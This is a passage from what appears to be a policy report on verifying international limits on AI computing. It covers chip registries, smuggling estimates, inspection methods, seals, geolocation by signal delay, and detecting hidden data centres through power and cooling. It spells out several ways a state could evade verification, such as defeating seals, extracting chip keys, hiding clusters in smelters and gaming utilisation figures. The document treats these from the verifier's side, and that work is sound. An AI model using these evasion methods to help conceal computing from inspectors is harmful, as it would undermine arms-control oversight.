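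Chips in transit can also create a false gap in the count. The five makers in the table above shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, or about 50,000 a day. If each chip spent two weeks between factory and data centre, about 700,000 H100-equivalents were in transit at any moment. A registry would have to record shipments within days to avoid counting these chips as missing.

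The formula accounts for honest mistakes but not for deliberate false reporting. A Prover that secretly kept 300,000 chips could make the balance exactly zero by leaving them out of the production figure, or by reporting them as destroyed and giving inspectors empty casings. A balance of zero is therefore reassuring only if the Verifier has checked production and destruction independently of the Prover.

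Real discrepancies can be hard to interpret even when the records are good. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips from 2023 onwards, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch AI, which cites these figures from press reports, says that some of the roughly 50,000 missing chips may have gone to China, but that it is also possible none did.

### Comparison with nuclear material

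The IAEA has kept similar accounts for decades. States report their stocks of nuclear material and any transfers, and inspectors compare the reports with what they find. The agency adds new material to the opening stock, subtracts removals and the closing stock, and calls the remainder "material unaccounted for".

Plutonium is harder to count than chips. A plant that extracts it from used fuel handles it as liquid and powder, so the operator has to measure it rather than count it, and some of it stays in the pipes. The IAEA expects a measurement error of about 1%. At a plant that extracts eight tonnes a year, that is 80 kilograms, and the agency treats eight kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb. Weapons programmes have had similar trouble. In 1996 the US Department of Energy could not reconcile 2.8 of the 111.4 tonnes of plutonium the country had acquired over five decades, a gap of about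 2.5%.

Chips are more like sealed fuel rods, which can be counted individually and carry serial numbers. The IAEA expects its counts of such items to match the records exactly. A dangerous quantity of chips is also a larger share of the total. 300,000 chips are 3% of the 10 million in the example, while one bomb's worth of plutonium is 0.1% of the plant's yearly output.

In other respects, nuclear inspectors have an easier job than chip inspectors. Uranium and plutonium are radioactive, and inspectors can wipe a surface with a cloth to pick up traces that reveal undeclared work. Chips leave no comparable traces once they are removed from a building. There are also far fewer nuclear plants than places that can house a server.

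The IAEA's best-known failure came before 1991, when Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while inspectors accurately accounted for the material it had declared. The agency later gained wider powers to look for undeclared activities. An audited chip registry could fail in the same way if chips were never recorded in it.

### Chips sold before counting began

A registry that opened today would have to account for tens of millions of H100-equivalents already sold. Owners would have to declare them, and the Verifier would compare the declarations with old sales records. Many of those records list a distributor or server builder rather than the final user. Public data would be of limited help because Epoch AI's figures start in 2022 for Nvidia and later for other makers, and do not subtract retired chips.

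The IAEA has done something similar on a smaller scale. After South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons, inspectors studied the old operating records of its enrichment plant to judge whether the country had declared all its uranium. They had the government's cooperation and only a few sites to examine.

Chips older than the registry would become less of a problem over time. If the total keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, they will make up 40% of it after one year and 16% after two. Epoch AI thinks an AI chip typically lasts three to six years, so most of the old stock should also wear out within six years, whereas plutonium remains usable for millennia. But an agreement that slowed chip production would also make the old chips' share fall more slowly, and they would matter most in the first few years, when the parties trusted each other least.

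### Smuggling

Export controls offer the best real-world test of whether governments can keep track of chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have still moved large numbers there. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, extrapolated from known cases and estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median of about 140,000.

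Larger cases have since become public. US prosecutors accused several Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips through a front company. According to Epoch AI, the indictment explicitly states only that $510 million of servers reached China, in April and May 2025, but implies that at least half of the $2.5 billion total did.

Epoch's own estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about 3% of the world's total and a third of China's. Epoch reached it by combining two methods:

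- It added up publicly alleged diversions, which came to nearly 300,000, then allowed for false allegations and undetected cases. Epoch guessed that 25% of smuggling comes to light, with a range of 10–80%. This gave a median of 530,000.
- It multiplied the number of sellers in China by the volume each might handle, using journalists' interviews and reports of sales. This gave a median of 700,000.

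The two results support each other, but they share some evidence, because the same chips can appear in a smuggling case and on the Chinese market. The guess about detection is the largest source of uncertainty, and nobody has a good way to check it.

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of over 450,000 chips for 2024 and 2025, close to Epoch's estimate of 466,000 physical chips. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, found that restricted chips were still reaching China through university purchases and Southeast Asian intermediaries.

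Smuggling suggests that chips are not easy to follow after sale, but it is little evidence about whether they can be counted at the factory. Nvidia's suppliers made the smuggled chips in known plants, and the chips became hard to trace only later. The US controls also had to work without help from the country receiving the chips. Selling them is legal in China, and Beijing has no duty to report them. Under an agreement, China would have to declare them like any other chips.

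A state might declare only some of its smuggled chips. If it declared 300,000 H100-equivalents when the true number was 660,000, the Verifier could not easily contradict it, because both figures lie within Epoch's range. The state would then have 360,000 left for a secret project.

### Chinese production and secret factories

Outsiders know less about Chinese chips than about Nvidia's. Epoch AI found estimates of Huawei's AI chip total for 2025 ranging from 200,000 (US Commerce Department) to 805,000 (the research firm SemiAnalysis). The lower figure may cover only chips made entirely in China, since Huawei had relied on dies from TSMC and imported high-bandwidth memory. Epoch settled on about 800,000 chips, equivalent to 530,000 Nvidia H100s (range 450,000 to 620,000).

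The uncertainty about Huawei's output, though large relative to that output, is small relative to the world's. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% by 2028 if it cannot obtain foreign memory. An agreement would still need inspectors inside Chinese plants, including those of SMIC, which makes Cambricon's chips. China could reasonably demand the same access to TSMC and Nvidia.

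A secret factory is harder to rule out. ASML's delivery records put an upper limit on how many EUV machines it could have, but SMIC can make AI chips with older equipment. The factory would also need HBM, packaging equipment and a large skilled workforce. Satellite images and power use could help reveal it, as a later section discusses.

A secret plant's likely output matters more than whether one could exist. If it made a tenth of what Huawei did in 2025, it would add about 53,000 H100-equivalents a year. At that rate, it would take nearly six years to make the 300,000 needed for a giant cluster, and the oldest chips would be wearing out by then. But it would take only about five weeks to make 5,000, enough for a project just above Baker and colleagues' lower limit.

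### Monitoring production under a treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would place AI chip production under international monitoring. Factories could continue to make the chips, because the institute expects them to be valuable for permitted uses. The drafters suggest starting with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), processor dies and all later steps up to server assembly, along with key inputs such as EUV machines. They expect little disruption to other industries, because AI chips are easy to tell apart from phone chips by their large HBM capacity and their circuits for multiplying matrices.

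Member states could sell AI chips to one another with a presumption of approval. The presumption would not cover chip-making equipment, because the drafters worry that a state might join, build its own supply chain and then withdraw. A chip lasts only a few years, but a factory can supply a country for much longer. States outside the treaty could buy neither chips nor equipment, which would give them a reason to join.

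If monitoring proved impossible, the drafters would consider banning new AI chips altogether. Inspectors would then have no new chips to track, but they would still have to visit factories to confirm that none were being made, and the world would lose the chips' benefits. Both monitoring and a ban depend on the governments that host the main suppliers. Without the cooperation of Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, inspectors could not enter the most important plants.

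### Consumer graphics cards

Graphics processors for video games can also run AI software, but Epoch AI does not count them. A Verifier who traced HBM would also miss them, because they use ordinary graphics memory. In 2023, the United States restricted exports of one of Nvidia's gaming cards, the RTX 4090, to China because it considered the card powerful enough to warrant control.

Makers sell tens of millions of graphics cards a year, mostly to private buyers. A registry that tracked every card would burden far more people than the agreement is meant to restrain, and many entries would soon be out of date. A more practical rule would cover only large purchases, since a cluster needs thousands of cards. However, a secret project could get round this rule by placing many smaller orders under different names. Smugglers already fill smaller orders, and one Chinese seller told reporters that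 companies ordered 200 or 300 AI chips at a time.

Gaming cards have less memory and slower connections than data-centre chips, which makes them less efficient for training a large model. But a state with enough money could use them anyway. The count of AI chips therefore gives a minimum for the computing power available to a state, and it understates that power by more as gaming cards improve.

### Better algorithms and the tolerable gap

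A gap that is harmless today may become harmful because algorithms keep improving. To be cautious, Harack and colleagues assume this progress may be rapid.

Suppose that training some dangerous model takes 300,000 H100-equivalents today, that better algorithms halve this number every year, and that the world's total grows 2.5-fold a year from 10 million. The share of the total that a Verifier can afford to lose track of then falls fivefold each year:

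| Years from now | World total (H100-equivalents) | Enough for the dangerous model | As a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 million | 300,000 | 3% |
| 1 | 25 million | 150,000 | 0.6% |
| 2 | 63 million | 75,000 | 0.12% |
| 3 | 156 million | 37,500 | 0.024% |

The halving time is an assumption, but slower progress would only delay the result. With a halving every two years, the share would still fall to about 0.07% after three years. A production cap would help by limiting the total, but the number of chips that matters would keep shrinking.

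An agreement to prevent one side from overtaking the other is less demanding, because it depends on how the hidden chips compare with everyone else's, and a fixed number of them matters less as the declared total grows. According to Epoch AI, the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, the 300,000 H100-equivalents that matched the record in June 2025 would be only about a sixth of it by the end of 2026. A Verifier that tracked 97% of the world's chips might therefore be able to rule out a secret project that rivals the leading developers, but not one that repeats what they did a few years earlier.

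## Checking the hardware at a declared data centre

A registry lists the chips a data centre should contain, and inspectors have to visit to check whether the list is correct. Scher and Thiergart think states could start these inspections immediately, with inspectors counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none are removed. The harder problem is that the Prover owns the equipment and is alone with it for most of the year.

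### The building and its wiring

Inspectors first compare the building with the floor plan in the declaration. They measure rooms, count racks (the cabinets that hold servers) and look for spaces missing from the plan. The IAEA has used laser scanners for similar work at nuclear plants, where a second scan can reveal new pipework. At a data centre, the best time for a first scan is during construction, before builders cover the cables.

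The inspectors then follow the wiring. Every power line should lead to declared equipment, and every data cable that leaves a hall should appear in the plans. An undeclared cable could link the declared chips to a hidden cluster nearby, or let data bypass the devices meant to record it. Cooling provides another check, because chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat. If a hall has enough cooling for 10,000 chips but declares only 2,000, the inspectors should ask why, although the operator may just be planning to expand.

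### Identifying a chip

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) introduced random inspection to this field and is the source of most of the procedure for checking individual chips. The Verifier chooses a chip by its serial number, and the Prover has to produce it. An inspector confirms the number, which shows that the Prover has not secretly sold the chip, then reads a log of the chip's activity and looks for signs of tampering. The inspection can take place in the data centre. To keep foreign inspectors out of the building, the Prover can instead take the server out of its rack, remove the storage drives and send the server to a neutral site.

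A serial number is weak evidence by itself. The Prover could print it on a different chip, or program a cheaper chip to report it.

A cryptographic key is harder to fake. The manufacturer stores a secret key, which is a long number, inside the chip, and the registry holds a matching public key. The inspector sends the chip a random message, the chip signs it with the secret key, and the inspector checks the signature against the registry. The message is different each time, so replaying an earlier reply doesn't work. But if the Prover extracts the secret key, or the manufacturer has kept a copy, any computer with that key can impersonate the chip. Shavit notes that hardware specialists expect an owner with unlimited physical access to defeat such protections. Most of these attacks damage the chip, however, and Shavit thinks an inspector who examined it afterwards would probably notice.

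Inspectors can also identify chips by accidental physical differences. Transistors vary slightly in manufacture, and a circuit called a physically unclonable function turns these variations into responses that differ from chip to chip. Despite the name, some of these circuits can be imitated. In 2010, Ulrich Rührmair and colleagues used machine learning to predict the responses of several designs. Close-up photographs of a chip's casing can also identify it, but they would not show whether someone had replaced the silicon inside. None of these methods detects a change that the manufacturer hid in the chip's design, a problem discussed in a later section.

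### Seals

A seal shows whether anyone has opened a server, rack or cable socket since the last visit. In one cheap method, the inspector covers a screw with glitter varnish and photographs it. The flakes settle at random, so anyone who breaks the varnish to turn the screw cannot restore the pattern, and a second photograph will show the change. Sandia National Laboratories in the United States developed a more refined version for arms control. It used reflective crystals in clear resin, which inspectors photographed under light from several angles.

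Seals do not prevent tampering, and a skilled attacker can sometimes leave them looking intact. Roger Johnston's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory studied more than 200 kinds of seal and found ways to defeat them all, often within minutes and with simple tools. A random pattern in varnish is harder to copy than a numbered tag, but an attacker might remove the varnish in one piece or cut through another side of the case. The Verifier must also keep the original photograph out of the Prover's reach and trust the camera that takes the later one.

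Seals also break by accident. A site with 100,000 chips, eight to a server, has 12,500 servers. If heat, cleaning and careless technicians break 0.5% of the seals each year, inspectors will find about 60 broken ones, and the Prover can hide a few deliberate breaks among them. Scher and Thiergart describe a stronger alternative, an enclosure that destroys the chip when it detects tampering. Its makers would have to be very sure that a bump would never trigger it.

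### How many chips to check

Random checks can find swapped chips in the same way as false registry entries, but the formula needs a slightly different form to stay accurate when inspectors check a large share of the stock. If the Prover has swapped *k* of a site's *N* chips for cheaper ones, and the inspectors check *n*, the probability of catching at least one is very close to

*P* = 1 − (1 − *n*/*N*)^*k*.

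For a site with 100,000 chips, this gives the following numbers:

| Swapped chips | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 |
| 100 | 3,000 |
| 10 | 26,000 |
| 1 | 95,000 |

At large sites, the number of checks needed depends on the share of chips that the Prover has swapped. If the share is 1%, about 300 checks are enough whether the site has 100,000 chips or a million.

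The calculation assumes that inspectors choose each chip independently and always recognise a false one. If they recognise only half of the false chips, they need about 600 checks. Opening 38 servers with eight chips each is also not equivalent to 300 independent checks, because a Prover could put all 1,000 false chips into 125 of the 12,500 servers. A random sample of 38 servers would then include at least one of those 125 only about 32% of the time. To be safe, the inspectors should open 300 servers.

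Shavit's own formula is for finding forbidden training runs. It assumes that each chip saves a fingerprint of the model's weights at random times, on average *f* times a day. Over a monitoring period of *d* days, a chip saves at least one fingerprint with probability 1 − e^(−*fd*). If each chip performs *a* operations a day, a run of *H* operations that lasts *T* days needs at least *H*/(*aT*) chips. To catch it with probability *P* among *C* chips, the inspectors must check

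*s* = [ln(1 − *P*) / ln(1 − (*H*/(*aTC*))(1 − e^(−*fd*)))] × *d*/*T*

chips in each period. The factor *d*/*T* is there because a long run gives the inspectors several chances to find it.

Shavit worked through examples with one fingerprint every ten days, monthly monitoring and a 90% chance of detection. At a site with 100,000 chips, 60 checks a year would catch a run occupying about 4,000 H100s for a year. Catching one the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, would take 24,300 checks, because ten H100s could complete it in a year. A fingerprint is evidence of a violation only if the chip saved it after the run had passed the legal limit, so the detection guarantee covers runs at least twice that limit. The Verifier can correct for this by using half the limit in the calculation.

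A government could also spread a forbidden run across several companies so that each contributed only a few chips. Shavit proposes treating all their chips as one stock and sampling from the whole.

### Cheating that needs only one device

Random checks work well when the Prover has to alter many chips. A Prover that moves 5,000 of a site's 100,000 chips to a secret data centre must leave 5,000 dummies or empty slots behind, and about 60 random checks would probably find one. Hiding a large training run from the logs also requires tampering with thousands of chips.

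Other violations need only one altered or hidden device. If all the traffic leaving a building passes through one monitoring device, the Prover only has to corrupt that device. A single modified server could copy the confidential questions the Verifier uses to test a model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail, and no inspector could search a large building for one. Sampling offers almost no protection against these methods. The Verifier therefore has to keep the number of critical devices small, examine every one, and design the checks so that a stolen or hidden copy of a model is not enough to break the agreement unnoticed.

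Miniaturisation also makes whole clusters easier to hide. With four eight-chip servers to a rack, 5,000 H100s fill about 150 racks. Nvidia's later racks hold 72 chips, each more than twice as powerful as an H100, so about 30 racks can do the same work. These could fit in a large room labelled as storage on the floor plan, although their power and cooling would be harder to disguise.

### Watching the doors

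Between visits, the Verifier needs to know what enters and leaves the building. One precedent is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Harack and colleagues credit new ways of verifying missiles with helping to make the treaty possible.

Each side could keep up to 30 inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants for up to 13 years. The Americans chose the plant at Votkinsk in Russia, which was still making the SS-25, a permitted missile whose first stage resembled that of the banned SS-20. Their inspectors patrolled the perimeter, measured vehicles at the gate and X-rayed containers large enough to hold an SS-20. They could also have a container opened, at most eight times a year. In 1990 the two sides quarrelled over how much the X-ray machine would reveal about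 the SS-25, and the plant shipped several missiles without a scan before they settled the matter.

This practice is called portal monitoring, and it would suit a Prover that did not want foreigners among its servers. But it worked at Votkinsk partly because missiles are big, so inspectors could ignore any vehicle too small to carry one. A full rack weighs more than a tonne and has to leave through a loading bay, but a single AI chip on its circuit board fits in a backpack, so inspectors at a data centre would have to scan staff and their bags as well as lorries.

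### Repairs

AI chips fail often, and each repair gives the Prover a legitimate reason to break a seal and take hardware out of the building. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, faults in the processors or their memory interrupted training about 200 times in 54 days. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would have more than 20 such faults a day, or about 8,000 a year. Not every fault requires a new chip, but if the Prover could remove 8,000 working chips a year by declaring them broken, it would soon have enough for a secret project above Baker and colleagues' lower limit for large-scale work.

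To prevent this, inspectors could test each discarded chip and watch its destruction. The operator could keep spare parts in a sealed store inside the building, and technicians could work in front of cameras. The operator could also leave broken servers switched off in their racks until the next inspection, losing some computing power but breaking far fewer seals.

### The number of inspectors

Shavit estimated how many inspectors would be needed to check chips at random worldwide. The estimate is based on 10 million chips, each three times as powerful as an H100, and a training run of about 10^25 operations, which 314 H100s could complete in a year. Having a 90% chance of catching such a run within a month of its end would take about 232,000 checks a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, this requires 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

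The number of inspectors needed rises in proportion to the world's computing power. Shavit's hypothetical stock equals 30 million H100s, while Liang's figures imply about 44 million in July 2026. On the same assumptions, 44 million would require about 340 inspectors, rising to more than 2,000 after two years if the stock grew 2.5-fold each year. A Verifier would need far fewer if it looked only for larger projects. About 40 inspectors could catch a run that used 5,000 H100s for six months today.

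Guarding doors takes more people. Posting 30 inspectors at each of the 60 or so largest data centres, as was done at Votkinsk, would take about 1,800 people, and those sites hold only about a quarter of the world's AI computing power. Smaller sites matter too, because a developer can split training between them. The Verifier would have to rely mostly on cameras, and would then need seals and keys for those as well.

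### Locating chips with timed signals

A Verifier can check roughly where a chip is without visiting it. A trusted server sends the chip a random message, the chip signs it with its secret key, and the server measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives after time *t* shows that the chip is no farther away than

*d* = *ct*/2,

where *c* is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives a reply after five milliseconds, the chip is within 750 kilometres. It cannot be in Guangzhou, about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds.

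The chip is usually much closer than the limit suggests, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light and follow indirect routes, and network equipment delays them. The Prover can add further delay to make the chip seem farther away, but it cannot make the chip seem closer than it is. Measurements from several servers narrow the chip's possible location to the area where all the circles overlap.

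Each millisecond of unexplained delay adds 150 kilometres to the limit, so this method can often confirm the country but not the building. Scher and Thiergart consider this an advantage because a state can give evidence of where its chips are without revealing exact sites. But the Prover could also move chips from a declared data centre to a secret one 50 kilometres away without this method detecting the move. If the Prover extracted a chip's key, a computer in Singapore could answer for a chip in Guangzhou. A chip that is switched off does not answer, so an agreement would need a deadline after which inspectors treat chips that have not answered as missing.

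### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

The United States may soon require checks of this kind on exported AI chips. The House of Representatives has included the Chip Security Act, first introduced in May 2025, in its final version of the annual defence bill, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Congress had not passed the bill by 9 December 2026 but was on course to do so within days.

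The Act may not lead to any location signals. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism". This could be a timed signal or an on-site audit. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that the audits need only be "periodic", so owners might be able to move evidence before the auditors arrived. The objection is sound and would apply equally to a treaty. The department could also record the location and user of every exported chip, though the text does not require this. These records would be a useful start for a treaty registry, but would omit chips that stay in the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power.

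Industry has been divided over whether the requirements are practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the Act, recalls that Nvidia's representatives told him privately the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

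Nvidia already offers software called Fleet Intelligence that lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that it uses server data and signal delays. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require specialist cloud companies outside the United States to use the software. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes this as a shift from the company's earlier opposition to tighter controls. The announcement came as Congress was investigating how advanced Nvidia chips had reached China. US prosecutors now allege that Megaspeed, the Singaporean company with about 50,000 chips missing from Nvidia's site records, helped divert chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

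The software covers just over 100,000 chips, equivalent to about 3% of the three million Blackwell chips implied by Nvidia's earlier figures. Nvidia would not tell reporters whether the software could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). A smuggler has no reason to run it, so it is more useful for confirming where honest customers' chips are, which lets investigators concentrate on chips that never report.

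China objects to tracking functions in American chips. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors or kill switches. China's concern is understandable, because a function that reports a chip's location to a foreign company might also collect other information or help disable the chip in a crisis. Under a treaty, both countries could examine the code, and America's own chips would carry the same function. China's rejection of a tool for enforcing US export controls is therefore only weak evidence that it would reject a mutual system, but it suggests that China would not accept one controlled by Nvidia or the US government.

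### Military sites and containerised data centres

Armed forces are unlikely to let foreign inspectors into a command centre, and may not even disclose where their chips are. Harack and colleagues assume that military and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that future treaties may have to cover that work. They advise states to keep AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites when possible. Some users will still want their chips close by, for example at a base that must keep working if an enemy cuts its communications.

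One proposed solution is to build data centres in shipping containers and inspect them before they go to secret locations. The Prover would bring an empty container and its equipment to a neutral site. Inspectors from both sides would check the chips, install monitoring devices and seal the container, and the Prover would then take it wherever it liked. At agreed intervals, the Prover would bring the container back so inspectors could examine the seals and read the records stored inside. The Verifier would know how many chips the armed forces had and whether anyone had interfered with them, but not where they had been.

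Each side would worry about what the other had put inside the container. The Prover would fear a hidden radio beacon, which it could not search for after leaving without breaking the seals. A common solution in arms control is to supply several identical copies of each monitoring device, so that the Prover can choose one at random for use and take another apart to inspect it. The Prover would also have to stop satellites from following the container to its destination, perhaps by loading several lorries under cover and sending them in different directions.

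The Verifier has a bigger problem, because the Prover would have months alone with the container and could use a military laboratory to attack the seals. If each container held ten modern racks, three containers would provide about 5,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a small secret project. An agreement could limit the number of containers and stagger their returns so that some were always under inspection. It would also need a rule for containers that never came back, because a state might really lose some in wartime and the Verifier could not easily tell a destroyed container from a hidden one.

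## Electricity as evidence of hidden sites and hidden use

A state that moved 5,000 H100s out of a declared data centre would still have to power and cool them. A Verifier can therefore look for undeclared data centres by their power supply and waste heat. It can also meter the electricity used by a declared data centre, which might show that the chips are doing more than the Prover admits.

Both jobs start from an estimate of how much power a cluster needs:

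*P* = *N* × *p* × *k*.

Here *N* is the number of chips, *p* is the power per chip including its share of the server, and *k* is an overhead factor for cooling and electrical losses. For H100s, reasonable values are 1.4 kilowatts for *p* and 1.2 for *k*. With these values, 5,000 H100s need 8.4 megawatts (MW), about as much as 8,000 American homes.

Newer chips do the same work with less electricity. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* page estimates that in September 2026 the Nebraska data centre had the computing power of 199,000 H100s and 237 MW for its computing equipment, or 1.2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. For late 2028, Epoch projects 904,000 H100-equivalents and 395 MW, or 0.44 kilowatts each. The table applies the same 1.2 overhead to old and new hardware.

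| Computing power (H100-equivalents) | Site power with H100s | Site power at 0.44 kW per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 8.4 MW | 2.6 MW |
| 50,000 | 84 MW | 26 MW |
| 300,000 | 504 MW | 158 MW |

A cluster matching the world's largest in mid-2025 would be in the bottom row. A project just above Baker and colleagues' lower limit for large-scale work would be in the top row and much harder to find.

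### Finding undeclared sites

A site that draws hundreds of megawatts normally needs its own high-voltage line and a substation, where transformers reduce the voltage. Satellites can photograph both. Manufacturers build large transformers to order, so their sales records are also evidence. A site that draws 8 MW can use the same kind of local connection as a factory. The grid operator would still have a record of it, but a Verifier would have to pick it out from many legitimate customers of similar size.

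Cooling equipment is often the best clue to a large site. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a typical rack in other data centres. Operators usually remove the resulting heat with rows of large chillers or fans outside the building. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* calls this cooling infrastructure a key reason large data centres can be found.

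Epoch finds sites through news reports and satellite images, then studies the images together with permits and company disclosures. A model estimates how much power the site can use from the cooling equipment visible in the images. Epoch says it can estimate capacity "within surprisingly narrow margins". However, the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch's published method does not explain in detail how to analyse the images. A Verifier presenting such an estimate as evidence would need a procedure that others could repeat.

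Epoch's results also come from sites that their owners built openly. A state with a secret data centre would not publish its permits, and it could choose cooling equipment that was hard to recognise. Even with an exact power figure, a Verifier who did not know whether the chips matched the Omaha site's current or projected mix would be uncertain about the computing power by a factor of nearly three. A photograph of a roof cannot show which mix is installed or what the chips are calculating.

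Infrared images can help distinguish a working site from an empty building. Wasil and colleagues consider them particularly promising because an owner can hide computers from view more easily than the heat they give off. They add that building underground or pumping the heat into a large body of water can make it less visible.

Water can hide the heat from a small site more easily than the heat from a large one. Warming one cubic metre of water by 1°C takes about 4.2 megajoules, so all the heat from an 8.4 MW site would warm a flow of two cubic metres per second by 1°C. Even a small river could absorb that. A 504 MW site would need 120 cubic metres per second for the same temperature rise, which is more than the average flow of the Thames through London. A large lake or the sea would work better, but the intake and outflow pipes would be substantial structures.

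### Disguised sites and private power stations

A state could also hide a data centre inside another industry that uses a lot of electricity. An aluminium smelter needs about 14 megawatt-hours for each tonne of metal, so one that makes 300,000 tonnes a year draws about 480 MW continuously. A cluster of 300,000 H100s would look similar on the grid operator's records. A Verifier could detect the cluster by checking whether the smelter received enough ore and shipped enough metal to account for its electricity use. This check would not work for a cluster of 5,000 H100s in a corner of a real smelter, because the cluster would add less than 2% to the smelter's electricity use.

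Wasil and colleagues give another example, a data centre inside a power plant. The electricity would never reach the public grid, and the heat would mix with the plant's own. Coal plants use several per cent of their output to run pumps and fans. At a 1,000 MW plant, 8.4 MW would be less than 1% of output and easy to pass off as part of that consumption. Taking half the output would be much harder to explain, since the plant would burn far more fuel than its deliveries to the grid required.

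A data centre with private generators can avoid the grid operator, but the generators leave other evidence. Meta's Prometheus data centre in Ohio draws an estimated 691 MW, and TechSpot reports that Epoch's evidence included permits for natural gas turbines and images of cooling equipment. A secret site might have no public permits, but turbines on this scale need a gas pipeline and release hot exhaust. A few megawatts of gas engines would attract less attention, because factories and hospitals have them too.

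National electricity statistics are too coarse to reveal a single site. Wasil and colleagues cite economists who compared China's reported growth with its energy use to check whether the growth was exaggerated, but that comparison covered the whole economy. China uses roughly 10,000 terawatt-hours a year, or more than 1,100 gigawatts on average. Even a 504 MW data centre would use less than 0.05% of that, and ordinary losses in power lines are about a hundred times larger than the data centre's share. Local records would be far more useful, but a foreign Verifier might have to obtain them by espionage.

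An agreement could make outside detection easier by banning concealment. Wasil and colleagues suggest a commitment like the one in the START nuclear treaties, in which each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites and similar means of observation. If it also covered cooling systems, a Verifier that found heat pipes running from an unmarked building into a lake could demand an explanation without first proving that the building contained AI chips. For sites of a few megawatts, though, outside observation will mostly produce lists of places to investigate, which the Verifier would have to narrow down using informants or chip records.

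### Metering a declared site

At a declared data centre, inspectors know how many chips there should be and can install their own meter. Suppose a site has 50,000 H100s. If each needs 1.4 kilowatts and the overhead is 1.2, the site should draw

50,000 × 1.4 kW × 1.2 = 84 MW.

Another 5,000 chips would add 8.4 MW. A reading of 92.4 MW would be suspicious, but the Prover could bring it back to 84 MW by making the declared chips draw 10% less power. This would probably reduce their output by less than 10%, because a chip with a slower clock can also run at a lower voltage and use less energy per operation.

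Changes in the weather can also make extra chips hard to detect, because cooling takes more power on hot days. If the overhead factor varies between 1.15 and 1.25, the site's consumption varies by 3.5 MW in either direction, which is enough for about 2,000 extra H100s. Metering the servers separately from the cooling equipment removes this problem.

Baker and colleagues compare several places to put the meters. A few standard electricity meters could cover a whole site, but the Verifier would have to estimate how much of the electricity went to cooling, networking and ordinary processors. A meter on the unit that supplies power to each server leaves less to estimate. A device between each AI chip and its power supply is the most precise option, but it requires altering the servers and installing thousands of devices.

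Wherever the meters are, inspectors who trace the wiring must also look for power that bypasses them, such as an unmetered backup generator. They could compare the readings with the heat leaving the building. The meters must run continuously or at unpredictable times, since a Prover that knew the schedule could pause its hidden work before each reading.

Simple meters work well for showing which servers are switched on. The Verifier can use them to count chip-hours, the number of chips in use multiplied by the hours they run. It still has to decide whether the declared work explains those hours.

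### Compute accounting

Compute accounting compares the total work the chips did with the work the Prover declared. A large excess suggests undeclared use. The comparison is valid only if the declared work took place, which a Verifier can test by rerunning parts of it, as described in a later section. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do the accounting.

**Counting chip-hours.** The Verifier measures the chip-hours and calculates how many the declared work should have needed:

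chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation).

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical peak that a program achieves. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so utilisation ranges from less than 1% to about 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the programmers' skill. Training commonly reaches around 50%.

A small error in the assumed utilisation can hide a large project. If 50,000 H100s run for 30 days, they accumulate 36 million chip-hours. Suppose the Prover declares a training run that would use all of them at 40% utilisation. If its engineers secretly reached 45%, the run would take only 32 million. The other 4 million would be free for hidden work, equivalent to more than 5,500 chips running for the whole month.

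To be safe, the Verifier could assume that the Prover reached the highest utilisation possible. An honest company with less efficient software would then seem to be hiding work. Baker and colleagues suggest that the Verifier could help such a company improve its software, though a rival state may not want to. The Verifier would also have to estimate the best possible utilisation for each kind of work, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved research problem.

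The Verifier can estimate how many operations the chips performed by multiplying the energy they used by the number of operations they perform per joule. One problem is that chips often discard intermediate results during training to save memory, then calculate them again later. These repeated operations use electricity but are not included in a basic count of the calculations that training requires.

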